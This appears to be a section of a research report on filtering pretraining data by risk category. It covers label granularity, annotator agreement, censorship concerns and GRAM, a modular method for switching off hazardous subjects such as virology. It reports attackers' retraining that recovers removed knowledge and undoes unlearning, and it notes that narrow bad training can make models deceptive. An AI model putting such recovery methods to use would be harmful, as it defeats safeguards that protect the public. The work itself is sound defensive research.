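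The developer can deal with this by meeting its legal duties first and then dividing the remaining deletions. Suppose the law requires it to delete 2,000 particular documents from the personal-data pool. That leaves 8,000 deletions, too few to prevent any harm in the weapons pool, so the best total falls to 10,000 units. If the developer could accept 1,000 more deletions, it could meet the duty, remove 9,000 weapons documents and prevent 12,000 units of harm. Even a developer that refuses to compare harms in common units makes such trade-offs, since any way of dividing a limited number of deletions protects some people and not others.

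### The case for grouping

The most obvious advantage of grouping is that it saves computation. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes small language models that label documents for training. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, takes about 10.3 GPU-hours per million documents on a fast processor. Reflection AI had 97 billion web pages left after removing exact copies, so one pass over them at that rate would take about a million GPU-hours, a quarter of what Beam's pretraining took. Five separate models of the same size, one for each risk, would take five million. A simple word list could rule out most pages beforehand and reduce both totals, but a small developer may still have enough compute for only one pass.

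This is a good argument for reading each document once, but the developer doesn't have to reduce the result to one score. The labelling model spends most of its time reading, at about 50,000 tokens a second, and writes only a short list of labels, so one more question about the same document adds little time.

Documents can also belong to several categories at once. A forum post may give a woman's address, call her slurs and urge readers to visit her. One filter for everything harmful would delete it without anyone deciding whether it was mainly a privacy or an abuse problem. The single label works well here because deletion is the right treatment for both.

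But a court judgment might quote the same slurs and give the same address. The developer should then mask the address and keep the rest, but can't work that out from the label "harmful" alone. The *Dolma* team used different actions within one pipeline. It cut toxic sentences out of web pages. It replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders if a page had five or fewer, and dropped the page if it had more. It removed any Reddit post that contained such details, because the posts are so short.

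The team was surprised to find that its filters for quality, toxic content and duplicates mostly removed different text, so their losses added up. If one filter removes 7% of a corpus and another removes a different 15%, the developer loses 22%. That is a reason to plan the filters together and set a single limit on total deletions, which a developer can do while keeping the categories separate.

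### Do finer labels cause more errors?

A more technical argument for grouping is that classifiers get worse as the number of categories grows. Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, had trained annotators label 20,000 social media comments for sexism at three levels of detail. The best of the organisers' own models did much worse at the finer levels:

| Task | F1 score |
|---|---|
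| Sexist or not | 0.82 |
| Four categories of sexism | 0.59 |
| Eleven finer types | 0.32 |

Some of the eleven types were rare, and one had only 47 training examples. The F1 score here averages all categories equally, so failures on rare types lower it a lot.

People also have trouble sorting items into many or overlapping categories. In *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), three annotators sorted notes about misleading posts by subject. All three chose the same category for 17.9% of the notes when there were 60 categories, and for 28.7% after the researchers merged some to leave 42. *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026), on sexism in videos, warns that annotators can become overloaded when they must weigh overlapping categories.

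These results are evidence against dividing data risks into dozens of types, but weaker evidence against keeping five apart. Kirk and colleagues' categories were all varieties of sexism, and their model had to pick exactly one. A phone number and a slur are much easier to tell apart, and a document can be marked for both.

Merging categories can also hide errors. HarmFormer, Mendu and colleagues' classifier for web pages, uses one shared network with a separate output for each of five subjects. Its F1 score is 0.85 for the combined "toxic" label, but scores for single subjects range from 0.91 for sexual content to 0.51 for hate and violence. A developer who looked only at the combined score would not learn that the filter performs poorly on hate and violence.

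Labels also differ in how far people agree on them. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures how much annotators agree beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators of tweets had an average kappa of 0.71 for adult content but only 0.25 for scams, although they agreed more than 97% of the time on both. Scams are so rare that annotators who nearly always answer "no" will agree by chance. If chance alone would produce 96% agreement, then 97% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.01/0.04, or 0.25. A shared threshold based on raw agreement would therefore treat the less reliable scam label as equal to the adult content label.

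*Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020) explains that fine categories work only with enough examples and consistent annotators, while coarse ones may mix such different things that the resulting classifier is unusable. A sensible compromise is to separate two categories only if the developer would treat them differently. Confusing two types of insult does no harm if the developer deletes both, but deleting a virology paper mistaken for an insult can deprive the model of useful science.

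### Treatments that serve several categories

Deduplicating training data reduces how often a model recites phone numbers and novels. Marin's pipeline, for example, removed 2.33 billion of its 18.71 billion documents as duplicates, according to Held. Running the process separately for privacy and copyright would be wasteful.

The developer can use the same operation for both categories, but each needs a different check afterwards. Someone has to mask the last remaining copy of a private address and find out where the last remaining copy of a novel came from.

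One good set of records showing where documents came from can help a developer comply with a licence, find the pages named in an erasure request, and check which model wrote a set of example answers, in case training on them passes on that model's unwanted behaviour.

### A label that can stretch

A broad label can also expand beyond its original purpose. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that methods for making AI safe work equally well for censorship, because the methods don't determine what counts as harmful. A government can require developers to prevent "harmful content" and later extend the term to political criticism, perhaps in the name of national security.

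A developer can control a model through its pretraining data, through post-training, and through filters or instructions at the time of use. Pretraining filters are the hardest to misuse, since they require access to the whole training process and enormous computing power. They also have the deepest effect, because a model can't describe an event that was missing from its training data unless someone adds the information later or puts it in the prompt. Keyword lists can remove a particular event from the data, and classifiers built from language models can remove a viewpoint.

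Ball and Hackemann's main evidence comes from China, where 2023 rules require AI output to reflect "socialist core values". Citing a 2024 newspaper investigation, they describe companies that filter out problematic information and build lists of forbidden keywords. Researchers have found that Western models also censor their answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, apparently because state control has shaped so much of the available text in it. But Chinese developers also train their models to refuse political questions and filter the answers, so a finished chatbot's refusals don't show how much the pretraining filter contributed.

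Some published corpora show how easily politics can end up under a safety label. *OmniCorpus* (2024), which describes a huge collection of web pages with images, trained models to score advertising, political content, toxic content, sexual material and fluency. It then discarded documents with too many advertisements, "inappropriate content" or poor language. This description leaves unclear whether political pages were removed or only scored. JT-Safe is more open and lists politics among the subjects it filters out.

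Suspicion of broad filters can also lead developers to do too little. The Spanish corpus *esCorpius* (2022) was not filtered by web address because its developers wanted to avoid "any kind of censorship". That protects political writing but gives up an easy way to exclude sites that exist only to publish pornography or home addresses.

Ball and Hackemann discuss two opposing objections. One is that they exaggerate the danger, because governments can censor in other ways, such as banning foreign models, and democratic courts protect free speech. They reply that this protection depends on states being willing and able to enforce the law. The other is that adults should be free to ask for what they like, so research on such controls should stop. They reject this because unsafe models can contribute to suicides and help criminals. Their proposals include disclosure to independent auditors, tests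 for suppressed information, and enough competition that users can choose another model.

Separate labels would help with only part of this problem. A government that wants to remove criticism can create a precise category for it, and a better classifier will remove it more thoroughly. But if a developer says it removes "instructions for making nerve agents", an auditor can check that claim against a sample of the deleted documents. If the sample contains newspaper editorials, the developer is removing more than it said. If the label were "inappropriate content", the auditor couldn't tell whether the editorials fell under it.

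### Several tags on each document

A developer can keep most of the savings from grouping by reading each document once and attaching several tags. Each tag then has its own threshold and its own treatment:

| Invented document | Tags | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Forum thread with slurs and a woman's address | Toxic; personal data | Delete |
| Court judgment quoting the thread | Quotes toxic text; personal data | Mask the address and keep the rest |
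| Virology paper from a pirate site | Hazardous knowledge; unlawful source | Delete this copy, then decide whether to train on a lawful one |
| Licensed story about a lying AI | Fiction about AI | Keep, and add examples of honest AI |

The developer can also change one threshold without rereading the corpus. It could include a virology paper in the training data for a model on its own servers but leave it out for an open-weight model.

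Idahl and colleagues have built models that give each document 18 labels, covering properties such as educational value, depth of reasoning, commercial bias, content safety and the presence of personal data. A developer can use these labels to select, for example, pages that show careful reasoning and contain no personal data. The team has published labels for more than three billion documents. It labelled about 500 million of them in three and a half hours, using 3,936 processors.

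The labels are still too coarse for the five data risks. Personal data gets a yes-or-no label, while everything "inappropriate or harmful" shares one five-level scale, and no label specifically covers weapons knowledge or text about deceptive AI. The team measured its models against answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro rather than human judgments, and hasn't yet tested whether filtering by these labels improves a trained model. Commercial models sometimes refused to label harmful pages, so people had to label some of them by hand. The team acknowledges that someone could use the labels to find unsafe or private pages.

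Held explains that the text alone can't show whether a copy is lawful, so Marin keeps a separate catalogue with the origin and licence of 152 data sources. Its pipeline then sorts documents into 200 groups, based on 40 topics and five levels of quality. To decide how much to use from each group, the team trained more than 1,000 small models on different mixtures and fitted a formula that predicts test scores from the mixture.

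Marin groups text by topic and quality, not risk, but it shows that one pipeline can treat 200 kinds of text differently. A developer could use similar experiments to estimate how quickly deleting documents reduces each harm. These experiments might work for insults, which small models can produce. They would work less well for weapons knowledge, because a small model may be useless to an attacker regardless of its training data.

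### GRAM: subjects that a developer can switch off

Even with tags, the developer must either include a virology paper in a given model's training data or leave it out. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this choice, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), from the company AE Studio, working with Anthropic. GRAM trains one model on everything but confines what it learns about each sensitive subject to a part of the model that the developer can remove.

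A language model consists of many layers, and each layer contains a large block of artificial neurons. GRAM adds a few small blocks, or modules, beside the large one, with one module per subject in every layer. If h is the input to the layer, the combined output is

core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

where each m is 1 if the developer has switched that subject on and 0 if not.

During training, the label on each batch of text determines which parts of the model learn from it. For a virology batch, the model uses both the core and the virology module to make its predictions, and the module always learns from the result. In the main experiment in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the researchers froze the core for only about half of these batches, although the paper describes it as frozen while the model learns from such text. Letting the core learn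 from the rest makes the model better at the subject but weakens the separation between core and module. For general text, the researchers sometimes switch on a random module as well, so that the core works properly whichever modules are present later.

The researchers first tried GRAM on two million children's stories, treating four topics, including alien encounters, as sensitive. They gave the finished model a story about a boy who hears a strange whirring sound outside. The boy found a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and saw tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

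Each model's score is the fraction of training after which an ordinary model predicted the text equally well. A score of 1 means the model predicts the text as well as the fully trained ordinary model.

| Method | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after an attacker's retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, one model | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering, five separate models | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
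| An unlearning method applied after training | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering. Retraining almost completely undid the unlearning. The scores for removed topics look high because most of a story about aliens is ordinary English, which every model learned.

The next experiment used an 800-million-parameter model and four more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in the uncommon programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised or private code. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the training text. GRAM again performed about as well as separate filtered models, with a fifth of the training compute. Four modules, each on or off, allow 16 settings. The researchers tested six: no modules, each module alone, and all four together.

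Roland and colleagues then trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and tested the setting that kept only virology. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects. The larger models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones, though.

LoRA, the add-on form of fine-tuning, did about as well as GRAM in most of these tests. GRAM's clearest advantage came when the researchers hid half of the labels. With an ordinary filter, which treats unlabelled text as harmless, the model still learned the sensitive subjects and scored 0.85 on them, compared with 0.60 with GRAM. The researchers suspect that once labelled papers have made a module good at virology, most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers goes into that module too.

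This could matter a lot for a subject that behaves like the invented weapons pool, where a filter that finds only half the documents achieves nothing. But the researchers hid the labels at random, whereas a real classifier makes systematic mistakes, such as missing papers with unusual vocabulary. Nobody knows whether GRAM would work equally well with such mistakes.

### What GRAM can't do yet

For the realistic subjects, the attackers in these tests retrained the model on only about half a million tokens per subject, far fewer than in the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the knowledge, as with filtered models. They measured only how well the models predict text, not whether the models could help with a real task, and they don't know whether post-training would weaken the separation. Some dangerous skills may be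 too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

In an online discussion of the work, someone asked whether advanced models could work out the missing knowledge or learn it from documents in a prompt. One reply was that a developer could still monitor what users put into a hosted model, and that relearning a subject from millions of tokens takes computing power. For an open-weight model, the developer could delete the sensitive modules before release. AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, a company newsletter, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named GRAM as a promising method for making open-weight models safer.

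GRAM suits hazardous knowledge because a vetted laboratory may have a good reason to switch virology back on. It is less clear who should be able to switch on strangers' home addresses. While the module exists, the company still holds the addresses, and a module that had memorized a novel might count as an infringing copy under the Munich rulings. The experiments on children's stories tested up to 20 modules, far fewer than the people or publishers who might ask for removal. Switching off a toxic-text module might also make the model worse at recognising abuse. Deception may be the worst fit, because training on bad medical advice or insecure code can make a model deceptive, and a developer wouldn't know to assign either to a deception module.
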